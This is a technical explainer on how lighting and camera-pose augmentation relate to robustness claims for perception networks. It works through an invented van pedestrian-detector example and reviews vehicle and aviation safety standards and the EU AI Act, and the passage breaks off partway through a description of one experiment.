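# Data augmentation for lighting and sensor-pose variation, and how far it supports robustness claims in perception networks

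## What changes in an image when the light or the camera moves

A perception network is a neural network that uses sensor data to estimate what is in a scene and where it is. Cars, warehouse robots and spacecraft rely on these networks, mostly with cameras and sometimes with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A network that does well on images like those in its training set often does badly after sunset, or after a mechanic refits the camera a few centimetres higher. Developers usually address this with data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the data (darkened, recoloured, shifted or tilted), with the labels kept or adjusted to match. They often then claim that the network is robust. Whether the augmentation supports that claim depends partly on how closely the altered copies resemble the effects of real changes in light and camera position or angle, so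 this section first explains the physics and geometry of those effects.

### Outputs, training and accuracy measures

The network's output depends on the task. A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("car", "cyclist") and a confidence score. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. A bird's-eye-view network combines images from several cameras into an overhead map of the surroundings. A pose estimator returns the position and orientation of an object or of the camera.

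Training works in much the same way for all of them. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, describe it for a small network at the chip company NVIDIA that steered a car from camera images. For each image, a loss function (here the squared difference) measures how far the network's steering command is from the human driver's. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out how to change each of the network's about 250,000 adjustable numbers, its weights, to reduce the loss. Repeating this over many images produces a network that fits its training data.

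A detector's predicted box usually counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box is high enough. This ratio is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around a car is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The two share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, which gives 0.67. The car counts as found if the threshold is 0.5. *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Deep Vision for Real and Synthetic Data* (Carlson, Skinner and colleagues, 2018) uses a stricter threshold of 0.7 for cars, under which this one is missed. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of true objects found. Recall does not include false alarms, so most papers also report average precision (AP), which combines recall with the share of predicted boxes that are correct, across all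 score cut-offs. For segmentation, the same overlap ratio is calculated from the pixels of each class, and the main figure reported is its mean over classes.

### From the lamp to the pixel

Light falls on a surface and the surface sends part of it towards the camera. In the simplest model the intensity at each pixel is a product,

$$I = R \cdot S,$$

where the reflectance $R$ is the fraction of light that the surface returns in each colour and the shading $S$ is the light that reaches it. *Relighting from a Single Image* (2024) builds on the assumption that a change of light alters only $S$ and leaves $R$ alone. Its shading term can take on colour and exceed 1, because a grey term capped at 1 could not represent a coloured lamp or an overexposed patch. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) adds a third term for what the product leaves out, such as the glint on a car bonnet. Note that $S$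 varies from pixel to pixel. When the sun moves, the edge of a shadow slides across the road although no surface has changed, and no single brightness factor applied to the whole image can reproduce that.

The camera then has to count the light. During the exposure, photons free electrons in the sensor in proportion to the light intensity, as *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) sets out. Photons arrive at random, so the count $n$ follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues (2026), in *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind*, add three kinds of noise that do not depend on the light: read noise from the electronics, banding (whole rows slightly too bright or too dark) and the rounding error of conversion to whole digital levels. With $K$ for the gain and $b$ for the black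 level, the value that the sensor gives in total darkness, the recorded number is roughly

$$D = \mathrm{clip}\left(K n + N_{\text{read}} + N_{\text{band}} + N_{\text{round}} + b\right).$$

Less light makes an image darker and also increases its noise relative to the signal. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons on average fluctuates by about 100, or 1 per cent. A pixel that collects 25 fluctuates by 5, and if read noise adds the equivalent of another 5 electrons, the two combine to about 7, or 28 per cent of the signal. Raising the gain amplifies signal and noise alike. It also amplifies calibration errors. Mohammadi and colleagues describe low-light images amplified 100 to 200 times, in which a small error in the assumed black level produces a visible colour cast in the dark areas. A camera with automatic exposure responds to falling light with a longer exposure, a higher gain or both,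 so a picture taken at dusk may have the same average brightness as one taken at noon, but with more noise and motion blur.

Later processing cannot undo clipping. Intensities above the sensor's maximum all become one number, and those below the black level all become another. With a low sun behind it, a white van and the sky may both come out as 255, and the van's outline is then missing from the data.

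Cameras process the sensor's output before most networks receive it. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception*, list ten steps of conventional camera processing, including filling in the missing colours at each pixel, denoising, white balance (rescaling the colour channels so that grey surfaces look grey), tone mapping, sharpening and compression. Several of these steps are nonlinear. The version in *BurstGP* (2026) applies white balance, clips values to the range 0 to 1, corrects colour, applies a gamma curve that raises each value to the power 1/2.2, and then applies tone mapping. Halving the light therefore leaves about 73 per cent of the original value after the gamma step. Halving the stored value instead imitates a scene with only a little over a fifth of the light, without adding the noise that such a scene would bring.

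The way raw sensor data is processed into an image can affect detection accuracy more than the time of day. Chen and colleagues paired the same small detector with six processing methods and trained each combination on a set of day and night street scenes. AP ranged from 32.8 to 38.0 on the day scenes and from 11.9 to 59.7 on the night scenes. The best night score is well above the best day score, but the difference between day and night results should not be read as the effect of light, because the two sets contain different scenes.

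### Sensor pose and the camera's own geometry

A camera's pose consists of three rotations and three translations. The rotations are yaw (turning left or right), pitch (tilting up or down) and roll (tipping to one side). The translations are sideways, up or down, and forwards or back. These six numbers are called the camera's extrinsics when they describe its pose relative to the vehicle or robot that carries it. The intrinsics describe the camera itself, mainly its focal length $f$, in pixels, and its image centre $(c_x, c_y)$; most real lenses also need distortion terms. Camera calibration means measuring the extrinsics and the intrinsics.

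Together they determine where a point in the world lands in the image. The extrinsics convert the point into the camera's own coordinates $(x, y, z)$, with $z$ the distance straight ahead, and the intrinsics convert those into pixels:

$$u = f\,\frac{x}{z} + c_x, \qquad v = f\,\frac{y}{z} + c_y.$$

Rotating the camera shifts near and distant objects by the same amount, while translating it shifts near objects more. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a yaw of one degree moves everything near the image centre by about 17 pixels, whether it is a parked car or a distant hill. A sideways shift of 10 centimetres moves an object 5 metres away by 20 pixels and an object 50 metres away by 2. Simulating a rotation therefore requires only the image and the camera intrinsics, except for a strip at the edge that the original camera did not see. Simulating a translation also requires the distance to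 every point, and even then the image lacks surfaces that were hidden from the original camera but would be visible from the new position.

### A moved sensor that the system knows about, and one it does not

The term "robustness to sensor pose" covers two problems, which papers do not always distinguish. In the first, the sensor has moved and the system has its new pose, as when a manufacturer puts a network developed on a saloon car into a van, measures the new extrinsics and enters them. In the second, the sensor has moved but the system still uses the old pose, for example because a kerb knocked the bracket or heat bent it and nobody has recalibrated.

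A small, undetected change in camera pitch can cause large distance errors without degrading the image. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is 1.5 metres above a flat road, a point on the road 30 metres ahead appears 50 pixels below the horizon. A system that knows the camera's height and pitch can calculate the 30 metres from that position. If the camera tips down by one degree and the system still uses the old pitch, the point appears about 17 pixels higher in the image and the system calculates 46 metres. If the camera tips up by one degree instead, the system calculates 22 metres. With the correct pitch, it would get 30 metres from both images.

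Bird's-eye-view networks are vulnerable to errors in the extrinsics because many of them use the extrinsics to choose which part of each image to sample for each place on the map. *NCGR* (2026) explains that wrong extrinsics shift the projected points, so the network takes features from the wrong image regions. In a stress test with simulated pose errors on five cameras, BEVFormer, an established network of this kind, scored 28.0 per cent on the composite detection score of the nuScenes driving dataset, while the correction method that *NCGR* proposes scored 39.7 per cent. The two performed about equally with accurate extrinsics, so the advantage comes from handling the mismatch. *RECO* (2026), which studies roadside cameras, distinguishes momentary pose noise from persistent miscalibration and tests models trained for momentary noise under persistent miscalibration.

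When a sensor's new pose is known, the geometry is right, but the view is unfamiliar. From a higher mount, cars show more roof and the road fills more of the frame. Recalibrating after an unrecorded move corrects the geometric mismatch, but the view remains unfamiliar. Some networks, including NVIDIA's steering network, take no extrinsics as input, so they cannot be given the new pose even when it has been measured.

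### Distribution shift and the augmented objective

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is used on. Lighting causes a shift when a detector trained on daytime streets is used at night, and pose causes one when a network trained with a camera at the height of a car's windscreen is used with one at the height of a lorry's. Accuracy can fall even when the shift is not dramatic. Carlson and colleagues compared two driving datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes, recorded at similar times of day, in similar weather and in nearby cities. KITTI has more blur and overexposure, and Cityscapes has a distinct colour cast. Tested on KITTI, a car detector trained on 2,975 KITTI images reached an AP of 79.1, and one trained on the same number of Cityscapes images reached 62.7. The streets also differ between the datasets, so not all of that gap comes from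 the cameras.

Augmentation tries to close such gaps in advance. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ labelled examples $x_i$. With augmentation, as Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, write it, the average also runs over transformations $g$ drawn at random from a distribution $Q$ that the developer chooses:

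$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \mathbb{E}_{g\sim Q}\ \ell(\theta,\ g\,x_i).$$

The transformation applies to both the image and its label. Changing the brightness leaves the box around a car where it was, but rotating the view requires moving the box with the car. At each training step, the program draws a new random transformation for each image and adjusts the weights. Over many steps, this amounts to descending the loss averaged over all transformations, without computing the full average. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Sparse Data Augmentation for Optimization with Provable Guarantees*, prove that for finite groups of transformations, and under certain smoothness conditions, one random sample drawn before training and reused throughout can also minimize the averaged loss, with fewer draws.

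A low value of the formula means only that the network performs well on average over the transformations drawn. A transformation to which $Q$ gives no weight contributes nothing to the sum, so if the developer never drew a pitch above two degrees, the objective does not measure performance at three. A low average can also include large losses on some transformations within the range. Suppose one network has a loss of 2 on 95 per cent of the draws and 60 on the remaining 5 per cent, and another has a loss of 5 on every draw. The first averages 4.9, so it scores better on the objective, though most people responsible for a vehicle would choose the second. Such bad cases occur in practice; Chen, Dobriban and Lee cite earlier work in which rotations picked by an adversary were enough to fool image classifiers.

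Their theory also assumes that the transformed data have roughly the same distribution as the originals. A slightly shifted photograph of a cat, for example, is about as likely as the unshifted one. Under that assumption augmentation reduces variance, but where it fails, the averaging introduces a bias and augmentation may not help. Robustness work tends to break the assumption. A developer who darkens daytime images to prepare for night is deliberately changing the distribution, so the theorems that show a benefit do not apply. The objective still makes sense, but experiments are needed to show whether minimising it helps at night.

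### Early history

Data augmentation is older than deep learning. Chen, Dobriban and Lee trace it back to at least 1992, when Baird built a generator that computed degraded versions of a given image. It became routine in image classification after 2012, when Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet contest with AlexNet. They cropped random 224 × 224 pixel patches from 256 × 256 images, mirrored some of them, and shifted each image's colours slightly at random. Carlson and colleagues describe the colour step as a way to make the network insensitive to the colour and intensity of the light, but add that such small changes do not reproduce the loss of information that real sensors cause.

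The early landmark in varying camera views is NVIDIA's 2016 steering network. Good human driving provides no examples of a car off course, so a network trained only on it doesn't learn to steer back. Bojarski and colleagues therefore mounted three cameras behind the windscreen, used the left and right images as views from a car that had drifted, and simulated other shifts and rotations by warping the image from the nearest camera. Because they had no distance measurements, they treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away, which distorts cars, poles and buildings. They then changed each steering label to one that would return the car to its proper position and heading within two seconds. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), NVIDIA's later account, gives the same reason for using shifted views.

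NVIDIA's augmentation prepared the network for a drifting car, which requires different labels from preparing it for a moved camera. A camera mounted 30 centimetres left of its usual position, on a car in the middle of its lane, records nearly the same image as a correctly mounted camera on a car that has drifted 30 centimetres left. The drifted car should steer back, while the car with the moved camera should carry straight on, so a network trained as NVIDIA's was would steer the latter off centre.

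Bojarski and colleagues first tested the network in a simulator that produced off-centre views by the same flat-ground warping as the training data, so this test could not reveal any harm the warping caused. On the road, the car then steered itself for about 98 per cent of a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns between roads. They report no drive with a network trained without the shifted views, so it is unclear how much the augmentation contributed to that figure.

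## Stating the robustness claim before training

A robustness claim can be tested only if it specifies the conditions in measurable units, the performance measure, the threshold, and how certain the developer must be that the network reaches it. The claim "robust to lighting and sensor rotation" leaves open how much light, how much rotation and how well the network has to perform, so no test could contradict it. The best time to write the claim is before training, because its ranges determine which augmentations and test images the developer needs. A developer who picks the threshold after seeing the results is also likely to pick one that the network passes.

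### A pedestrian detector moved from cars to vans

An invented example, used from here on, shows what such a claim involves. A company has trained a pedestrian detector on daytime images taken from cars, with a camera 1.5 metres above the road and a focal length of 1,000 pixels. It now wants to use the same camera and detector on delivery vans, with the camera at 2.0 metres, both by day and at night. The detector takes no extrinsics as input and returns only boxes, so the claim covers whether it finds pedestrians, not any distance that other software calculates from the boxes.

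The company can start by describing the light in terms of illuminance, the amount of light falling on a surface, measured in lux. Midday sun gives about 100,000 lux and street lamps often give around 10. Dusk and street lamps can give the same reading but differ in colour and direction, so the company also states the sun's elevation above the horizon. It measures glare separately, because a low sun adds little light to a flat road but can still hide a pedestrian standing in front of it. The measure of glare is the angle, seen from the camera, between the pedestrian and the sun or an oncoming headlamp.

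| Light condition | Sun elevation | Illuminance on the road, van's headlamps off |
|---|---|---|
| Day | above 5° | 500 to 120,000 lux |
| Low sun and twilight | 5° to −6° | 1 to 5,000 lux |
| Night on lit streets | below −6° | 1 to 50 lux |

The limits on camera angle have to allow for mounting errors and cargo weight. If the van's wheelbase is 3 metres and cargo pushes the rear down by 5 centimetres, the camera tips up by nearly one degree. The company allows two degrees either way in pitch, yaw and roll. It bases the distance range on braking. A van at 50 km/h that takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² stops in about 33 metres, so the company asks for detection out to 40 metres. At that distance, a person 1.7 metres tall is only about 43 pixels high in the image.

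Written out in full, the claim is:

> On dry urban roads at up to 50 km/h, with the specified camera 2.0 metres (± 5 cm) above the road, the detector finds at least 95 per cent of pedestrians who are 5 to 40 metres ahead, at least half visible, and at least 10 degrees from the sun or any oncoming headlamp. A pedestrian counts as found if a predicted box has an intersection over union of at least 0.5 with the true box. At the same score cut-off, fixed before the test, the detector averages at most one false box per 100 images. Both figures hold at each of nine camera angles in each of the three light conditions. The angles are the nominal angle and the eight combinations of ±2° in pitch, yaw and roll. The test must show both figures with 95 per cent confidence in each of the 27 cases.

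The confidence level determines the size of the test. If the detector finds 97 of 100 pedestrians in one combination, the result does not support the claim, because a detector with a true rate of only 93 per cent would do at least that well more than one time in twenty. Even with no misses, the company needs 59 pedestrians per combination, the smallest number for which a detector with a true rate of 95 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. The 27 combinations together need 1,593 pedestrians, or several times as many if the detector misses some. These have to be different people in different places, since thirty frames of one person within a second provide little more information than a single frame.

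An average over all conditions would take much less testing but, like the averaged training loss, it can hide bad cases. If nine in ten of the test pedestrians appear by day, a detector that finds 98 per cent of them by day and only 70 per cent at night still passes, with an average of 95.2 per cent. The company therefore makes its claim about the worst of the 27 combinations. Within each combination, the rate is still an average over streets, clothing and glare angles, so a detector could pass and yet miss most people in dark coats if few of them appear in the test. If the company cares about dark coats at night, it has to make them a separate condition.

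### Four grades of claim

Developers use "robust" for claims much weaker than the one for the van, and sometimes for stronger ones. These claims fall into four grades, ordered by the evidence they require.

Grade 1 is average performance under the training transformations. The company might darken and tilt its car images at random during training, then apply the same program to held-out car images and measure the average detection rate. This requires no new driving. A pass means that the network has learned to handle the program's alterations on unfamiliar images, but the developer chose both the alterations and how often they occur.

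Grade 2 is performance everywhere in a parameter range. With $R(c)$ for the detection rate under a transformation $c$, $Q$ for the distribution used in training and $C$ for the stated range, grades 1 and 2 require respectively

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim Q}\,R(c)\ \ge\ 0.95 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{c\in C}\,R(c)\ \ge\ 0.95 .$$

The usual evidence for grade 2 is a sweep, a test that varies the conditions in steps and records performance at each. The steps must be small enough to make a drop in performance between them unlikely, and the sweep must include combinations of conditions, such as the darkest image at the steepest pitch. For some networks and simple transformations, a mathematical proof can replace the sweep.

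Both grades can rest entirely on synthetic images, but the severity settings of those images then have to be related to physical units. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, describes a road-sign detector that keeps its required average precision of 0.90 up to a simulated haze of 0.5. The 0.5 is a setting of the haze model, and someone still has to establish what visibility in metres that represents. *A-BDD* (2024), a set of driving images with simulated rain, fog and sun glare, has the same problem. Its developers chose the settings for each effect's five intensity levels by inspecting the images, so a detector's pass at glare level 3 cannot be expressed in lux or degrees.

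Grade 3 covers performance in named real conditions, including the van claim. Supporting that claim requires images from vans with the camera at 2.0 metres, on streets that do not appear in the training data, along with light-meter readings and surveyed camera angles. Night-time vehicle tests can supply some of this evidence. A network that passes at grade 3 may still fail at grade 2, because the 27 combinations do not include, for example, a pitch of one degree. A synthetic sweep is a reasonable way to look for problems between the real test points, provided its results agree with the real ones where both exist.

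Grade 4 claims cover unlisted shifts, such as a new type of flickering street lamp or a tinted replacement windscreen. No test set can cover these directly, because choosing the test images amounts to writing a list. An independent team can hold back some kinds of shift until development is over, which at least shows how the network copes with a few surprises. The other source of evidence is long use on the road. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, 3,000 hours without a failure support a rate below one per 1,000 hours with 95 per cent confidence. But that inference assumes that future driving will resemble those 3,000 hours, which is false when an unlisted shift occurs.

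Augmentation provides little support for a grade 4 claim. *A-BDD*, drawing on earlier research, reports that no known augmentation method improves robustness consistently across different data and kinds of shift. How to measure neural-network robustness is also unsettled; iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a summary of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, calls its characterisation an open research area.

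### What the vehicle standards ask for

A system's operating domain is the set of stated conditions in which it is meant to work. Vehicle standards call it the operational design domain, and ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), sets out how to describe one. The description covers scenery, environmental conditions (including illumination) and dynamic elements such as traffic, and it has to be testable. The standard distinguishes the operating domain from the target operational domain, which is the conditions the vehicle will meet where it is deployed. A street whose lamps have failed may fall below 1 lux, which puts it in the van's target domain but outside its operating domain. ISO accepts that no description will cover everything in the target domain, so it asks for an objective boundary and for fallback manoeuvres when the vehicle crosses it.

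ISO 34503 lets whoever writes the description choose the level of detail, and it does not cover basic test procedures. It puts aspects internal to the vehicle in an informative annex, which gives guidance but sets no requirements. Camera height and angle would most naturally go in that annex, so a developer could probably follow the standard without mentioning sensor pose.

ISO 26262, the established safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers hardware and software faults but, as Abbaspour (2026) points out, is not designed for the performance limits of AI components. A detector may miss a pedestrian at dusk even though its hardware and software are working as designed. ISO 21448 covers such cases for functions that depend on sensors and the software that interprets their data. Under this standard, developers look for the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, including conditions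 not yet known, which brings it close to grade 4. Developers set the acceptance criteria for the remaining risk themselves.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both of these standards to AI. According to its introduction, applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for the document to give detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. It instead calls for a safety argument specific to each project. Data augmentation has a modest place in ISO's August 2024 draft, which lists it with other training measures in an informative annex.

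Hawkins's road-sign detector, a worked example written for the British standards body BSI, shows how a developer following ISO/PAS 8800 derives each target from its own analysis. A safety analysis of the vehicle first sets how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. The developer converts this into a probability of missing any one sign, then uses the frame rate, speed and braking distance to work out how often the detector must succeed. The resulting requirement is to detect stop signs correctly in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres. Further requirements limit false detections and cap position error at 1.2 metres. The developer then translates all three requirements into an average precision of at least 0.90, and has to justify that this figure is enough to meet them.

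The example is more specific than most robustness claims, but some of its terms are too imprecise to settle a dispute over whether a detector meets them. The detector must keep its 0.90 over listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage. Ambient light is given only as "normal", "bright" and "dark", with no lux figures. None of the requirements includes a confidence level. Where there is no stop sign, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that at least 99 per cent of such frames should be free of false detections. Taken literally, the requirement allows a false-detection rate of up to 99 per cent, so almost any detector would meet it.

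The listed ranges do not include sensor pose. A footnote says that the images should reflect the camera's mounting position on the vehicle, but the sample check of that requirement compares the performance and resolution of two cameras without mentioning where either was mounted. The developer also starts from a network previously used on an autonomous truck, because it considers the driving scenes similar enough. The company with the vans could make the same argument about its car images, but would need to test whether it was right.

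The listed ranges give up to 1,728 combinations, because rain, fog and glare angle have four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage have three each. Hawkins requires data for every combination that can occur but sets no minimum number of images for each. Showing a 95 per cent detection rate with 95 per cent confidence in each of the 1,728 would take about 102,000 signs, even if the detector never missed one, so in practice a developer has to choose which combinations to test separately. Hawkins adds extreme values to the test set, and combinations that experts consider hard, such as fog with an obscured sign in low light.

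### Aviation guidance and the EU AI Act

For aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. EASA asks applicants to define a machine-learning component's operating domain through parameters and their ranges, and to show that the data cover that domain. Applicants also define the performance metrics, and the paper sets no general minimum detection rate for camera systems.

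Article 15 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article gives no figures. It does not apply yet because an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics and employment must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI embedded in products under most EU product-safety laws must comply from 2 August 2028.

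Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and vans. They need type approval, in which an authority certifies a vehicle model before it goes on sale, and the Act lists the type-approval laws in Section B of its Annex I. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to products under those laws, and Article 15 is not one of them, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles. The European Union treats civil aviation the same way, and it has now moved machinery, which can include warehouse robots, to Section B as well. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, which should apply by 2 August 2028.

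## Augmenting training images for lighting

The delivery-van company has labelled only daytime images, but its claim also covers lit streets at night. It can collect images at night and pay people to label them, or alter the images it already has. The simplest alteration multiplies every pixel value by the same number. The most computationally demanding ones simulate how light travels through a modelled scene, or use a second neural network to redraw the street as it might look after dark.

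### Brightness, contrast and colour

Photometric augmentation changes pixel values and leaves the geometry alone. With pixel values $I$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and $m$ for the image's mean grey level, the standard operations are

$$I' = \mathrm{clip}(a\,I), \qquad I' = \mathrm{clip}\big(m + c\,(I-m)\big), \qquad I' = I^{\gamma}.$$

The factor $a$ sets the brightness and $c$ sets the contrast. The exponent $\gamma$ darkens the mid-tones if it is above 1 and lightens them if it is below 1, while pure black and white stay the same. A common range for $a$ and $c$ is 0.6 to 1.4. These operations imitate a change in exposure or in the camera's tone curve. They do not reproduce lighting effects that vary across the scene, such as the edge of a shadow, or add the noise of a darker scene.

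Developers often take these ranges from an earlier project, so it helps to convert them into amounts of light. If the camera applies a gamma curve with exponent 1/2.2 and no other nonlinear step, multiplying the stored values by 0.6 imitates about a third of the light, and multiplying them by 1.4 imitates about twice the light. The range covers roughly a sixfold change in light, whereas the van claim covers 1 to 120,000 lux. Automatic exposure reduces much of that difference in image brightness, but the night image is still noisier.

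A lamp of a different colour changes the balance between red, green and blue in an image. Multiplying each channel by its own factor approximates this, but it cannot reproduce cases where two surfaces match under one lamp and differ under another. Hue shifts are less realistic because they move every colour the same distance round the colour wheel. They might turn red into green and green into blue, which no lamp does, but they may still teach a network to rely less on colour.

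Xiao, Guo and colleagues (*Generalization Gap in Data Augmentation*, 2024) tested how well such operations substitute for real lighting changes. They photographed ten toy dogs under two lamps, with three light colours and five intensities, and trained six small networks to tell the toys apart. One training set covered all 15 light settings, and another of the same size had only the middle one. To imitate the other 14 settings, they photographed a grey card under each and multiplied the colour channels by the measured ratios. They also tried random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and tuned the ranges over 200 rounds for each network. The test images showed the same toys under light that rose and fell continuously.

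| Training images | Mean accuracy of six networks | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| One real light setting | 33.0% | 26.4% to 38.2% |
| One setting, multiplied by grey-card ratios | 88.6% | 82.5% to 94.4% |
| One setting, tuned random changes | 89.3% | 82.1% to 95.1% |
| 15 real light settings | 98.9% | 98.1% to 99.7% |

Augmentation recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the networks that relied on it still made about ten times as many errors as those trained under 15 real settings. The figure for tuned changes is optimistic because Xiao and colleagues scored each tuning round on the test images. They also placed the lamps to avoid shadows, which suits a method that multiplies the whole image by the same factors. A street has shadows, headlamps and lit windows, so the gap between augmentation and training under real lighting could be larger there. But a detector trained on many different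 streets would probably lose less accuracy than the networks that fell to 33 per cent, which had seen only ten toys under one light.

### Painted shadows, sun glare and lens flare

*Random Shadows and Highlights* (2021) is an early method for varying the light within an image. It draws a four-sided shape from the left edge of the image to the right, multiplies the pixels inside it by a random factor between 0 and 1, and multiplies those outside by a factor between 1 and 2. The shape imitates the shadow of a building or the light from a window. It does not depend on the scene, so the shadow does not bend where the road meets a wall. The shadow also has no tint, although outdoor shadows are often bluish because the sky lights them. The ranges were chosen by trial, as wider ones gave better accuracy in the paper's experiments.

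On a set of small photographs in 200 classes, an ordinary classifier misclassified 63 per cent of the shadowed test images. Painting shadows on half the training images cut this to 45 per cent without increasing errors on unshadowed images. Training with painted shadows also raised an object detector's average precision on shadowed images, averaged over classes, from 0.639 to 0.705. However, the same program painted the training and test shadows, so this is grade 1 evidence, from which we can infer little about real shadows. Random gamma and colour changes helped the classifier much less, but they were at a disadvantage because their ranges let gamma fall to 0, which turns every pixel white, and brightness fall to 0, which turns every pixel black.

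The glare and shadow images in *A-BDD*, the 2024 set of altered driving images, follow the scene more closely. The company neurocat made them from 1,820 daytime photographs. Its program uses a segmentation map to find the sky and places a sun there, while a separate network estimates the distance to each point. The program then uses the positions of the sun and each object to work out where the shadow should fall, and projects the object's outline onto the road. It also shades the objects themselves. A flat outline only approximates the shadow of a solid object. The set includes no night scenes because neurocat had not adapted its methods to them.

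To test the images, neurocat further trained a segmentation network that had a mean overlap score of 61.4 per cent on its own dataset and 50.7 per cent on real rainy scenes from another. Training on the glare and shadow images gave scores of 50.7 to 51.3 per cent on the rainy scenes, depending on the intensity level. A simpler sun effect from the open-source library Albumentations gave almost the same result, 50.7 to 51.1 per cent. Adding rain streaks gave the highest score, 52.1 per cent. These small gains are biased upward because neurocat kept whichever of 30 training passes scored highest on the same rainy scenes. It did not test segmentation on real glare or at night, so the experiment supports no claim about either.

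Simulating lens flare requires addition instead of multiplication, because stray light from a headlamp adds to the light from the scene. The sum is correct only on a linear brightness scale, so a program working from ordinary photographs must first undo the camera's gamma curve. *SLCFormer* (2025) adds artificial flares to night photographs to train a network that removes them. It undoes the gamma curve with an exponent drawn at random between 1.8 and 2.2, then scales the colour channels by 0.5 to 1.2, adds noise to the background, and shifts, rotates, stretches and blurs the flare before combining the two. Developers could use the same procedure to augment a detector's training images.

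The flares themselves may be too uniform. Their shape and colour depend on the lens, and *FlareX* (2025) reports that networks trained on earlier flare collections perform poorly on the variety of real flares. It adds 3,000 image pairs, rendered in the 3D program Blender, that vary in light intensity, number of reflections inside the lens and amount of dirt on the glass. The van company uses a single camera model, so it could instead use that camera to photograph a bright lamp in a dark room, with the lens clean and then dirty.

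### Noise and raw sensor data

A digitally darkened daytime image is much cleaner than a real night image. Because a count of $N$ photons fluctuates by $\sqrt{N}$, its signal-to-noise ratio is also $\sqrt{N}$. Leaving other noise aside, a tenth of the light and a digital division by ten have these effects on a pixel that counts 1,000 photons by day:

| Image | Mean signal | Fluctuation | Signal-to-noise ratio |
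|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime original | 1,000 | 32 | 32 |
| Same scene with a tenth of the light | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Original divided by ten | 100 | 3.2 | 32 |
| Original divided by ten, with noise added | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Dividing by ten shrinks the noise along with the signal, so the network is trained on images with less noise than real night images have. Independent fluctuations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the program has to add random noise with a standard deviation of 9.5 to raise the total standard deviation from 3.2 to 10. It should also add the camera's read noise.

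Darkening an image also cannot restore detail that clipping has removed. Suppose the side of a white van would give a reading of 400 and the sky behind it 900, on a sensor whose scale stops at 255. Both pixels record 255, and dividing by ten turns both into about 26, so the van is indistinguishable from the sky in the augmented image. With a tenth of the light, the sensor would have recorded 40 and 90, and the van would have stood out clearly.

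These corrections work best on raw sensor data, before the camera's processing has smoothed the noise and made the brightness scale nonlinear. The program subtracts the black level and divides by the gain to estimate the count at each pixel. It reduces the count, adds the noise, applies the gain the camera would use at night, and clips and rounds the result. It then runs the camera's usual processing, so the network trains on the kind of image it will receive in use. A company that kept only processed images must first reverse the processing, which it can do only approximately.

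The developer can calculate the range from the camera's settings. Suppose the van's camera exposes for 1/2,000 of a second at noon, in 100,000 lux, and for at most 1/50 of a second under street lamps, in 10 lux. The light falls by a factor of 10,000 and the exposure lengthens by a factor of 40, so each pixel collects 1/250 as many photons. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons at noon collects 40 at night, and its signal-to-noise ratio drops from 100 to about 6. The longer exposure also adds motion blur, because a van at 50 km/h travels 28 centimetres in 1/50 of a second.

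Even with the right noise and blur, the augmented image is still lit by the daytime sky. It lacks the bright pools under street lamps with dark stretches between them, and pedestrians whose legs are lit by a headlamp beam while their heads and shoulders are in the dark. Adding these requires knowing where the lamps and surfaces are.

### Ray-traced lighting

Ray tracing calculates how light travels from each source, via the surfaces it strikes, to the camera, which produces shadows, reflections and coloured light. *ISETHDR* (2024) models night driving scenes this way, with a full spectrum for each light source, and uses them to evaluate sensors designed for scenes with extreme differences in brightness. The developer sets the range of lighting directly by placing lamps and choosing their power. Modelling takes work because every object needs a shape and a material, and any feature left out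 of the model, such as a wet zebra crossing, will be missing from the images.

In *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026) compared ray-traced lighting with simple image operations. They moved a virtual camera through 102,197 steps in a simulated environment and rendered each view under a default light and nine others. They then trained a network, without object labels, to give similar outputs for nearby views and different outputs for other views. They trained a second version to also group images by their lighting. For comparison, they trained both versions again with changes to brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and gamma in place of the nine rendered lights. To measure what each network had learned, they froze it and trained one further layer to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

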